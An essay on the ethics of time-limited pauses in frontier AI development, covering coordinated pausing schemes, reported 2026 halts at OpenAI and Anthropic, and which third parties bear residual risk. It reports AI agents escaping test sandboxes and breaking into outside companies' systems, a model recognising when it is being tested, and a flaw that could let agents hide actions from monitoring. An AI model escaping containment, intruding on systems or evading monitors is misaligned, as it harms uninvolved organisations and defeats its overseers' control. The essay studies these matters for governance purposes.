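# The ethics of time-limited pauses in frontier AI development and who bears their residual risks

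## What is a time-limited pause in frontier AI development?

A time-limited pause in frontier AI development is a halt to specified work on the most capable AI models that ends on a set date or when a stated condition is met. Campaigners have called for one since 2023. In the summer and autumn of 2026, two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, stopped parts of their work for between eleven days and several weeks, and in November Anthropic announced that it had postponed its next large training run until January. By then, no group of companies or states had agreed to a joint pause. So far, a handful of people have decided whether to pause, but the risks that remain during and after a pause affect many more people.

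### Pause, pacing and moratorium

A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. The frontier moves every few months, so any definition of it has to be relative. In *Coordinated pausing*, a September 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Alaga and Schuett define a frontier model as one that comes close to or exceeds the average capabilities of the most capable existing models, and that also differs from other models in its scale, design or resulting mix of capabilities and behaviours. They say the vast majority of models fall outside this definition.

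A pause on frontier work would therefore cost ordinary users less than many of them suppose. Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, observes that people who hear "slow down AI" tend to picture someone pulling the plug on ChatGPT. In fact companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow, and everybody could go on using today's models as before. (This also means that whatever danger today's models pose would carry on through the pause.)

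Pacing means slowing capability gains without halting them. In practice, pacing and pausing overlap. OpenAI announced its August 2026 halt in a post about "pacing", and a company may well slow its overall progress by stopping one training run for a month. The distinction still matters because some of the strongest advocates of pacing reject a pause.

A moratorium stops a whole class of work across the field, whatever tests of any particular model have found. Some moratoria have a fixed term, but others do not. A 2025 open letter, for example, asked for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* listed the letter as a call for a "superintelligence moratorium" with over 50,000 signatories. This is formally a conditional halt, but nobody can say what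 would meet the condition, or roughly when, so it could last for decades. A conditional halt is time-limited in a useful sense only if the people who impose it can describe the evidence that would end it and have some reason to expect that evidence within a year or two.

### Who decides, what stops, and how it ends

A single developer can pause without anyone's permission, but it loses ground to its rivals. Rodriguez estimates that a month's pause today would lose a developer about a month of its lead, and expects that loss to grow. If a rival's AI systems come to do all the work of AI research, that rival could make several months of progress during the same pause.

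Several developers can agree to pause together, which spreads the burden among them. In a September 2026 statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. Antitrust law is an obstacle because it restricts agreements among competitors to hold back their products.

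A government can order companies under its jurisdiction to pause development. The nearest case so far concerned access to finished models. Export controls led to a suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. States could also commit to a pause by treaty, with inspections modeled on nuclear arms control. Such a treaty looked unlikely in September, when both President Trump and the Chinese newspaper Global Times rejected a prominent call for a slowdown, as the newsletter writer Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

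Pauses also differ in which activities they stop. One is training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns from a very large body of data. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. Companies also run unreleased models on their own computers to write code, do research or take tests, and they release models to customers. A halt to one of these activities leaves the others running. This matters because the incidents that prompted the halts of 2026 happened during the testing or training of models, often before release, so a pause on releases alone would not have addressed that danger.

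A pause can end on a fixed date, which anyone can check, but the date arrives whether or not the safety work is done. It can instead end when a condition is met, such as the developer showing that its model is safe. The length of the pause then depends on the size of the problem, from almost no time if the developer can show safety at once to years if a fault takes that long to fix. Rodriguez likes this logic but doubts the tests it depends on. She reports that OpenAI's Astra model detected about half the time that it was being tested, and good behaviour in such tests is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Somebody also has to judge whether the condition is met, and if that is the developer, the developer decides when the pause ends.

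### The coordinated pausing scheme

The best-known model of a conditional pause has five steps. Alaga and Schuett proposed it in 2023, before any developer had tried such a pause on this scale.

1. Developers, outside auditors or academic centres evaluate every frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws in software, manipulating people or helping to develop biological weapons.
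2. When a model fails a set of evaluations, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it and does not release it. The developer also halts work on similar models, restricts access to any that are already on the market, and publishes no related research. This happens each time a model fails.
3. Other developers learn of the failure, from the developer directly, from a public announcement or through a third party. They too pause the development and release of similar models, restrict access to those already out, and hold back related publications.
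4. During the pause the developer contains the model, guards it against theft, investigates why it failed, and tries to make it safer.
5. Developers resume the paused work only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

Unlike a general moratorium, this kind of pause begins only when a particular model fails a test, and it covers only models that resemble that one.

The scheme has four versions. In the first and weakest, each developer pauses voluntarily and public pressure is the only sanction. In the second, developers agree among themselves to pause under given conditions. In the third, one auditor evaluates the models of several companies, all of which have promised to pause if any model fails. Passing notices through an auditor may also ease the antitrust problem. In the fourth, the law requires both the evaluations and the pause.

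Alaga and Schuett openly leave much of the difficulty unresolved. They do not say how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause. The threshold has to be high because pausing is so intrusive, but low enough to catch a truly dangerous model, and they call the right balance an open question. Nor do they define which models count as "similar", although the reach of every coordinated pause would depend on that definition. By default nobody monitors compliance, so they suggest whistleblower programmes and auditors with powers to see documents and interview staff. In a footnote, they advise developers to plan ahead for pauses by lining up other projects for their idle computers. This is sensible management, but it also means that a company may keep working on other projects during a pause.

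In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93 per cent agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

### From the 2023 letter to the halts of 2026

The Future of Life Institute (2023), a campaigning non-profit, made the subject famous in March 2023, when it published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No major laboratory did so. According to Forkast, a frontier developer first stopped its largest training effort over safety in August 2026.

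By then some of the pressure came from inside the companies. On 28 July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and soon had 1,224. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz stresses that this was a request to prepare for coordination and did not ask for a change to the current pace. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

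A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped internal runs of frontier models in its research clusters wherever the models could execute code or reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then approved the remaining work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning (RL) training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned RL run on hold.

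On 7 August, OpenAI said that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the level of hacking ability that its own rules class as critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as possibly the first time a frontier laboratory has committed to slowing one of its own models over such a concern. It also notes that in February Anthropic gave up an earlier pledge to pause.

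OpenAI continued much of its work during the pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August, the day OpenAI announced the pause, that smaller-scale training and evaluations were continuing, and OpenAI wrote that the pause "did not halt all research". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the big RL run restarted on 28 August, after new security requirements took effect. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September, when the company declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release.

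Anthropic halted some testing and training after finding that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, says that the company stopped outside testers' cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its own as well. It also paused the riskier reinforcement learning (RL) environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises its tasks, for several weeks. The pause did not cover lower-risk environments or models already on sale. By the end of August, both kinds of evaluation were running again and most RL had resumed, though some high-risk environments remained closed pending manual review by staff. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the same halts on 1 September.

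Anthropic had done something similar in April, without any public alarm, when it froze all changes to its RL environments for roughly a month and flagged more than a tenth of them as faulty. This could be called a pause or, as engineers in many industries would put it, maintenance.

OpenAI's next halt was shorter and broader. Around 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet from what should have been a closed environment, and contacted another company's chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. RL training and internal use of frontier models resumed on 1 October, eleven days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Some internal work continued during the pause. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research environments,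 and they found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it repaired before training restarted. The public learned of the restart only on 23 October. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* adds that frontier training now runs without internet access until the company considers its safeguards adequate.

A day before that announcement, two outside evaluation groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a limited pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two groups had not verified the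 repairs.

As in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, the developers stopped, investigated, repaired and resumed, but they did not coordinate their halts. News spread as the scheme intends, with OpenAI's disclosure in July prompting Anthropic to examine its own tests, but each company then chose for itself what to stop and for how long. The trigger was mostly an accident, whereas Alaga and Schuett wanted developers to pause after a failed test, before an accident happened.

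AI companies have kept releasing new models since October. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, and thezvi mentions new releases of OpenAI's Astra and Sol later that month in *AI #196*.

### Amodei's two essays

Two essays by Amodei make the fullest argument for slowing down from the head of a frontier developer. The first, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), gives two reasons for his change of mind. One is that AI has begun to help build the next AI faster, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The other is the attack on Hugging Face. It did little damage, but he fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

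He thinks the pause campaigners of 2023 were wrong at the time, because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of strong ones and the extra months would have been wasted. Researchers now have plenty to study in today's models, and an extra year or two before capabilities become critical could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this needs an antitrust waiver from the US government, and that Anthropic's only unilateral promise was to admit observers, so any actual slowdown depends on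 its rivals. Third, democratic countries would coordinate with authoritarian governments, possibly including on a speed limit for self-improvement, which Amodei compares to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles. He says pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to pace the frontier.

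Amodei (2026) sharpens the distinction in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. He writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. But he is convinced that developers must slow down enough to get through the present period safely. He calls for legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build the next one.

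It is not obvious which kind of pause Amodei is rejecting. In June, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* had credited Anthropic with being the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. The worry about authoritarian states is a reason to oppose a pause by American companies alone, but a much weaker reason to oppose one that China joins. In his reply to the essay, Zvi Mowshowitz asks Amodei to say directly whether he would favour a pause that included all relevant parties. The objection about lost benefits would still apply to such a pause. Confidence that AI can be built safely might also remain a reason to oppose it, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of where that confidence comes from.

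With the second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as its developers intend). No incident had prompted the delay, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company will extend it if progress by January is not good enough. Anthropic also held back general release of some newer models until it gets better at detecting misuse. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, it will not use that model for research into more capable ones, though safety research is exempt. Anthropic has stopped specified work until a provisional date, with a condition for extending the stop. This is a time-limited pause even if it is not called one, so Amodei must be rejecting something larger.

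The delay is also hard for outsiders to check. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary from Tech Trenches that dwells on how soon the essay followed Anthropic's stock-market listing, notes that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the run begin. But it concedes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing to investors, where a false statement carries legal risk, and infers that something really was delayed.

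### The moral problem

A developer that pauses gets time to repair its systems, may escape blame for a disaster, and keeps its competitive position if its rivals also slow down. Amodei presents this last benefit as a merit of coordination, which would provide time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Benefiting from a pause is not wrong in itself, and developers are more likely to adopt a safety measure that does little harm to their interests.

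People still face some risk once a pause is in place, because existing models stay in service, developers outside the agreement carry on, and work resumes when the term ends. This is the pause's residual risk. It falls both on people who took part in the decision and on third parties, who had no part in it and may also have little share in its commercial rewards. Amodei writes in the first essay that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", but in the halts of 2026 society mostly learned afterwards what had stopped and when it had started again.

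Three families of moral theory differ on what would make such a pause acceptable. Consequentialists hold that the right choice is the one with the best expected outcome, counting everyone's harms and benefits. Rights-based theorists start from the claims each person holds against others, perhaps including a claim not to have danger forced on them, and deny that a good overall outcome is enough to cancel such a claim. Contractualists ask whether those who decide on the pause could justify it to each person it affects, on principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

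Suppose a pause made a worldwide catastrophe less likely but slightly raised the chance of a cyberattack on hospitals in a country that had no say in the pause. A consequentialist might approve if the expected benefits outweighed the expected harms. A rights theorist would ask what gave anyone the right to increase the risk to those hospitals, and a contractualist would ask how the negotiators could justify the pause to a patient there.

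## Who counts as a third party bearing a pause's residual risk?

### What residual risk means

In risk management, "residual risk" usually describes the position of an organisation that has taken precautions. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines it in Guide 73, its vocabulary for the field, as "risk remaining after risk treatment", where treatment is any step that changes the risk. BCMpedia's *Residual Risk*, a glossary entry, reprints the definition with ISO's two notes: residual risk can include unidentified risk, and it is also called "retained risk".

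"Retained" describes a company's position better than a bystander's because it implies a choice. A firm that insures its warehouse against fire but not flood has chosen to keep the flood risk. People exposed to the risks of someone else's decision have usually made no such choice. ISO's *Risk management* (2009), also known as Guide 73, also takes the organisation's point of view. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the objectives are mainly those of the organisation that manages the risk. A developer's objectives may include the safety of strangers. If they do not, a danger to strangers concerns the developer only when it might also harm the company, for example through a lawsuit.

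Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act covers the risks that AI systems classed as high-risk pose to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers must take measures so that the residual risk of each hazard, and of the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who judges this, but providers run the risk management, so they make that judgement first. The article covers only risks that better design, development or technical information could reasonably reduce, so it would not cover a patient who waits longer for a drug because AI research slowed down.

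Gabriela Ramos, who oversaw UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, objects to a similar arrangement in the industry's own plans for pacing. She argues in a column on Amodei's first essay that companies that profit from a product should not be the only ones to assess its risks and decide how much risk a society accepts. A first step towards meeting her objection is to record who bears which risks. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) offers a template in which anyone defending the use of an AI system names each group of risk-bearers and records the residual risk to each in a matrix. A pause needs a similar record because the total risk can fall while one group's share of it rises.

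### Risk that remains, risk that shifts and risk that the pause creates

People may face three different kinds of risk once a pause is in place.

The residual risk of a pause existed before it and continues during it, because models already on sale stay on sale and criminals keep misusing them. How much of this risk reaches a given person depends on the precautions that several people take in turn. Electropedia's entry *residual risk* (2013), part of an electrical engineering vocabulary, distinguishes the risk left after a product's designer takes protective measures from the risk left after its user does too. If a developer withholds its best hacking model and a hospital updates its old software, a patient in that hospital is still exposed to whatever risk remains and can do very little about it.

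Shifted risk moves from one person to another. For example, customers who cannot get a new model from a careful developer might buy one from a careless developer abroad, making the people near those customers less safe. This differs from *risk transfer* in risk management, which *Risk analysis and management. Basic concepts and principles* defines as sharing with another party the benefit or loss associated with a risk, typically through insurance. An insurer agrees to take on the risk and charges for it, whereas the people near those customers have neither agreed to the risk nor been paid for it.

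Created risk is risk that would not exist without the pause. The main example is a treatment that arrives too late to save some patients because the pause stopped the AI work behind it.

Only the remaining risk is residual in the narrow ISO sense, but people have to live with all three kinds. The distinction still matters because a developer's responsibility differs for each. By pausing, a developer causes the created risk and at least contributes to the shifted risk, along with whoever behaves carelessly in its place. Pausing does not cause the remaining risk, though the developer may well have caused it by building the models.

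### An invented case

The following case and its numbers are invented. Three developers pause for six months and keep their lead in the market. The pause lowers the risk of dying in an AI catastrophe from 2.0 to 1.5 per cent for each of the world's 8 billion people. But it also delays a treatment, so each of the ten million patients who need it faces an extra 0.8 per cent risk of death.

"Risk" here means the probability of dying. In many technical fields it means the expected number of deaths, and by that measure the pause is far better. The 1.5 per cent is remaining risk and the 0.8 per cent is created risk. The case has no shifted risk, so it is probably simpler than any real pause would be.

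The case also assumes more knowledge than anyone has. Nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe to a tenth of a percentage point or say exactly how many patients a six-month pause would affect. The delay to new drugs might be much shorter than the pause, since researchers could go on using existing models and the drugs would still have to pass clinical trials. There might also be no delay at all. The case sets these doubts aside to make the moral disagreement easier to see.

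### The baseline problem

In this case, an ordinary person is half a percentage point safer under the pause than under full-speed development, but 1.5 percentage points less safe than if nobody had built frontier AI. To harm someone usually means to make them worse off than they would otherwise have been, so whether this person has been harmed depends on which alternative we compare the pause with.

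The same argument arises with older technologies. A factory owner who halves the smoke drifting over a village is right that he has improved the villagers' air, but the villagers are also right that their air would be clean if he had built the factory somewhere else.

Developers will naturally prefer to compare a pause with full speed. By that comparison, the more recklessly a developer was working before, the more danger its pause removes and the more credit it can claim. Comparing a pause with a world without frontier AI also gives odd results. No pause could leave people safer from AI than they would be in that world, so even the best pause would count as a harm to nearly everybody. The patients' complaint that a pause delays their treatment would also mostly disappear, because without frontier AI the treatment would have come later still, or perhaps never.

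A moral baseline avoids both results. It compares people's actual position with the one developers owed them, such as the position they would be in if development had gone no faster than the safeguards allowed. This is probably closest to how most people think about a duty of care, but it assumes an answer to the question in dispute, which is what developers owe to people who never asked for frontier AI.

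It is best to separate the question of whether developers should pause from the question of whether they may expose people to the remaining 1.5 per cent risk at all. The first requires a comparison with what would happen without a pause. On that comparison, the patients in the invented case are about 0.3 points worse off on balance, and everyone else is 0.5 points better off. The second requires a comparison with a world without that risk, or with what the developers owed. A developer can be right to pause and still have been wrong to create the danger that made the pause necessary. The developer's defenders tend to focus on the pause and its critics on the danger, so each side can think the other is ignoring the facts.

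### The three-party model

Comparing levels of risk leaves out the relationships between the people involved. Hermansson and Hansson (2007) tried to fill this gap with a three-party model, which identifies who decides on a risk, who benefits from it and who is exposed to it. One person can hold more than one role. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson 2018) turned the model into a procedure. The analyst sorts people into the three roles, looks for combinations of roles that seem ethically troubling, and then weighs risks and benefits for individuals and examines their distribution.

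Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand (2026), in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*, set out the model's seven questions and apply them to a new type of small nuclear power station. One of their examples is Indonesia, which has never run a commercial nuclear plant and is considering an untried kind of molten-salt reactor from a company based in Singapore. Policymakers and manufacturers have made most of the decisions. People living near the reactor would get electricity from it and be exposed to its radiation risk, but they have had little say in the choice. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand conclude that the prime responsibility for safety should lie with whoever both benefits from an activity and decides to start it.

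The table puts the seven questions, slightly reworded, to the invented case.

| Question | Answer in the invented case |
|---|---|
| How far do the exposed people benefit from the exposure? | Everyone, including the patients, gets a lower risk of catastrophe. For the patients this does not make up for the delay. |
| Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair? | Moral theories disagree. Ten million people carry all of the created risk. |
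| Could redistribution or compensation make it less unfair? | Perhaps. The developers could pay for faster trials or better care, if someone can find out which patients the delay affects. |
| How far do those who run the risk decide on it? | Hardly at all. Three companies decide. |
| Do they have all the relevant information? | Only if the developers publish it. When OpenAI resumed training after its September 2026 halt, the public did not hear of it for three weeks. |
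| Are there exposed people whom nobody can inform or include? | Yes. They include small children and people who do not yet know that they will need the treatment. |
| Does the decision-maker benefit from other people's exposure? | In part. The pause that delays the treatment also leaves the developers' lead intact. |

The developers' directors make the decisions and benefit from them. An AI catastrophe would kill them along with everyone else, so they have a reason of their own to be careful about that risk. Most of them are not exposed to the harm from delayed treatment, so the patients have no similar assurance that the developers will look after their interests.

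The model is useful because it stops an analyst from adding up everyone's risks before noticing who bears them. Hermansson and Hansson leave the question of what is fair to whichever moral theory the analyst prefers, and they regard their list of questions as open to correction.

### Four tests

A third party is someone outside the decision who is exposed to its risks. There are at least four ways to test whether someone is outside it: whether they had any say, whether they consented, whether they share in the benefit, and whether they can avoid the risk.

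The test of having a say is based on the idea that people should take part in decisions that put them at risk. In *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics*, Jonker defends a version of this idea, called the Participation Principle, for risky projects in developing countries. On this test, a third party is anyone who should have been included in the decision under the principle but was left out. People can have a say without getting their way, so it would be strange to call a director an outsider to the decision because she argued against a pause and lost the vote.

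She has not consented, though, so a test of consent would make her a third party. The test would also misclassify someone who hears of a pause on the news, learns that it will delay her own treatment and still thinks it worthwhile. She accepts the risk, which removes much of her complaint, but other people still made the decision for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) adds that if consent were a general requirement, any resident of a town could forbid everyone else to drive there. With AI, some people would refuse consent to a pause and others would refuse consent to carrying on, so no permissible option would be left.

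If third parties were only people who don't share in the benefit, a successful pause would have hardly any, because a lower risk of catastrophe benefits everyone. The ten million patients would not qualify, even though their share of the benefit is too small to cover their loss. That shortfall is a reason to ask whether the pause treats them fairly, which is usually the question philosophers have in mind when they write about benefit. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of risky experiments in biology, cites Hansson's view that exposing someone to risk can be acceptable when it is part of an equitable system that works to that person's advantage. On this view, benefit may justify the risk, but the exposed person remains an outsider to the decision.

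Whether people can avoid a risk depends largely on whether they have warning of it. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues, 2025) applied Hansson's method to 129 services that process transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. In about 86 per cent of them, the operators could change the system instantly, so users who had joined freely and could otherwise leave at any time had no chance to withdraw their money first. A person who can avoid a danger has less to complain of than one who cannot, but being able to avoid it does not make that person a party to the activity that creates it.

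The best test of whether someone is a third party is whether they had a say. The other three tests help to show how strong a third party's claim is. Someone who never consented, gets little from the pause and cannot avoid its risks has the strongest claim.

### Customers, employees, shareholders and citizens

A business that pays to use a developer's models is a third party because it has no vote on a pause. Its claim is fairly weak, since it chose to use the models, profits from them and can usually find another supplier. Its own customers may have a stronger claim. A bank's clients, for example, did not choose the model that screens their payments and may not know it exists. Businesses and other buyers can still be harmed by the products they choose. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 international experts, who compared seven groups involved with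 AI. They judged AI users and affected members of the public to be the most vulnerable, and suppliers of computing power and data the least.

Employees range from insiders to near-outsiders. A chief scientist helps decide on a pause. A junior engineer may know a great deal about the risks but decide nothing, and an office cleaner has no more influence than a stranger. The petition that more than 1,200 employees signed in July 2026 let them speak publicly but gave them no vote. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the petition was not wholly independent of management. Unlike the patients, employees have pay, early information and the option of resigning.

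Some shareholders are decision-makers, such as a founder with enough votes to appoint the board. But a nurse whose pension fund holds technology shares has no real influence on whether a laboratory pauses. Axios reported that roughly 40 per cent of the stock market was tied to AI and that a record third of American wealth depended on the same shares. A great many Americans therefore have money at stake in a pause but no say in it. They are third parties as far as their savings go, though a financial loss is easier to compensate than a death.

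Treaties are a difficult case because governments decide on behalf of their citizens. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand count a local community that democratically chooses a type of power station as contributing to its own risk. By the same reasoning, citizens of a democracy that signed a pause treaty after open debate had a say, including those who voted for the losing side. Their say is limited, however, because a general election covers many issues. Children and foreign residents cannot vote in it at all. Where a government signs in secret or holds no free elections, its citizens are effectively third parties.

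### People exposed to models still in use

In the incidents of 2026, people outside a laboratory were exposed to its models. No pause caused these incidents, but they show who is exposed when a developer tests or trains models, and so who would remain exposed during any pause that allowed that work.

Besides Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents broke into at least one other company, Modal Labs, as OpenAI revealed on 21 July. Neither company had any say in OpenAI's test. According to Amodei, nobody was hurt, which is a fair reason not to exaggerate the episode. Both companies were still third parties, because someone can be exposed to a risk without being harmed.

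Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations on 23 July and the next day found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, according to Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations*. It informed the organisations and Irregular, its partner in the evaluations, on 27 July, and told the public on 30 July without naming the three organisations. TVC's *ИИ-модели Claude взломали системы трех организаций*, a Russian television report, adds that two of the organisations did not know until Anthropic contacted them, and that Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. The earliest incidents dated from April, so an organisation breached then waited nearly three months or more for Anthropic's notice.

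Irregular took part in the testing, so it was not a third party. The three organisations were third parties, as were the owners of 15 computer systems that downloaded a harmful software package published by one of the models, although one of those systems was an automated security scanner designed to inspect such packages. Better ordinary security might have kept the models out of at least some of the breached systems, so the organisations may have had some means of avoiding the risk, but they had no particular reason to expect an intruder from an AI laboratory's test.

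Anthropic's freeze on changes to its reinforcement learning environments was also in April. It may have overlapped with the earliest breaches, but it did not cover evaluations, where those breaches happened. OpenAI had a similar problem after its summer pause. Its big training run restarted at the end of August, and about three weeks later its research model contacted another company's chatbot. Repairs during a pause can lower the risk to outsiders without addressing every way a model might affect them.

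Anthropic sent its first notices three days after discovering the problem, which seems reasonably quick. But the organisations depended on Anthropic to look for the problem, recognise it and tell them. Ramos writes that the Hugging Face episode raises questions of accountability, liability and redress. Redress is easiest when a third party can be identified and contacted, as these organisations could, although one was hard to reach.

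### Patients waiting for a treatment

Patients who would die during a delay are much harder to identify. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years earlier. The head of a developer can thus understand quite well what a patient might lose from a pause, but his sympathy does not give other patients a say.

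In the invented case, each of the ten million patients is exposed to a created risk, though the great majority would survive with or without the pause. Even afterwards, nobody could identify the people the delay had killed. A doctor might know that a patient died in March and that the treatment arrived in June, but not that it would have arrived before March without the pause. These patients' risk of death is as real as anyone else's, but they are easy to overlook. They cannot realistically sue or ask for compensation, and they may not know they have lost anything, so the developers will receive no complaints from them.

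Patient organisations could comment on a proposed pause on patients' behalf, and developers could exempt medical research from it. But anyone who speaks for patients should remember that patients also face the risk of an AI catastrophe, and that some would accept the delay.

### Developers and states outside the agreement

A rival developer that had no say in an agreement to pause is a third party by the test of having a say, and it could lose money if the agreement ties access to customers or chips to good behaviour. But if it chooses to keep training powerful models while others stop, it may gain customers and expose the rest of the world to danger, including the people who live near the developers that paused. It can fairly object to unfair terms of trade, but its objection that the pause leaves it exposed to risk is weak, because it is increasing that risk itself.

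States outside a treaty raise the same issue on a larger scale. A government that refuses an invitation to join the talks has little ground for complaining that it had no say, but its ordinary citizens may never have heard of the invitation. They face much the same risk of catastrophe as ordinary citizens of the countries that signed, and had even less influence on the terms. For moral purposes, the third parties are these citizens rather than their government. What the treaty may legally demand of their state is a separate question.

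### Future people

People not yet born cannot take part in any decision made now. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand mention future generations as an example of people who are exposed to a risk but cannot be included in decisions about it. If having no say makes someone a third party, future people who will live with the consequences of a pause are third parties.

It is harder to explain how a pause could harm future people. Each of us grew from one particular egg and one particular sperm, and if our parents had conceived a child a month later, that child would have been someone else. A six-month pause changes who gets hired, who moves to which city and when couples decide to start a family. At first this affects a few conceptions, but the effects spread, and after a century or so, almost nobody alive would probably have existed without the pause.

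A woman born in 2110 might have a harder life because something went wrong during the pause. But if she is glad to be alive, she cannot complain that the pause made her worse off, because without it she would never have been born. For the same reason, she could not thank the developers for making her better off if the pause had gone well. This is the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous.

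On a person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist, or will exist whatever we choose, count. Effects on the woman born in 2110 therefore don't count, because her existence depends on the decision to pause, whereas effects on a baby conceived the week before the pause count in full. Many people find it hard to believe that this difference matters so much. One reply is that a decision can be worse because whoever lives in 2110 has a worse life, even if it is worse for nobody in particular. Another is that people, once they exist, can have claims against those who left them in danger, even if they owe their existence to the same decision. Either reply gives the developers a reason to care about the woman born in 2110, although she still can't make the ordinary complaint that someone has made her worse off.

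People who would never be born if a catastrophe wiped out humanity cannot be third parties, even though their absence might be the greatest loss, because they would never exist to be exposed to anything.

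## Does a pause reduce the risk to outsiders or move it?

In the last section's hypothetical case, a six-month pause lowered everyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe from 2.0 to 1.5 per cent. A real pause might lower the risk, leave it unchanged or raise it. Much depends on how developers use the time and what their rivals do meanwhile.

### State hazard and step hazard

State hazard is the danger that grows with each month that models of a given capability are in use, because a model that might act against its developers' intentions gets more chances to do so the longer it runs. Step hazard is the danger that grows with each gain in capability, because developers who train a stronger model do not yet know how it will behave. It depends on how far capability rises, however long the rise takes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the distinction in 2014. Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings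 and Development Deadlines*, compares it to the dangers of a mountain expedition, where climbers run one risk for each day they spend at altitude and another for each stretch they climb.

A pause stops step hazard while it lasts, because nobody is training stronger models, but state hazard continues because existing models are still in use. If a developer slows down without stopping, it still takes every step and spends more months at each level, so a slowdown usually has to produce something useful, such as better safety methods, before it makes anyone safer.

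Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, adds up these dangers using a hazard rate, which is the chance per month that catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The monthly rates add up to a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − e^(−H), where e is about 2.718. If the hazard is 1 per cent a month for a year, H is 0.12 and the probability is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11.3 per cent. This is slightly less than 12 per cent because the danger in the last month matters only if people have survived the other eleven.

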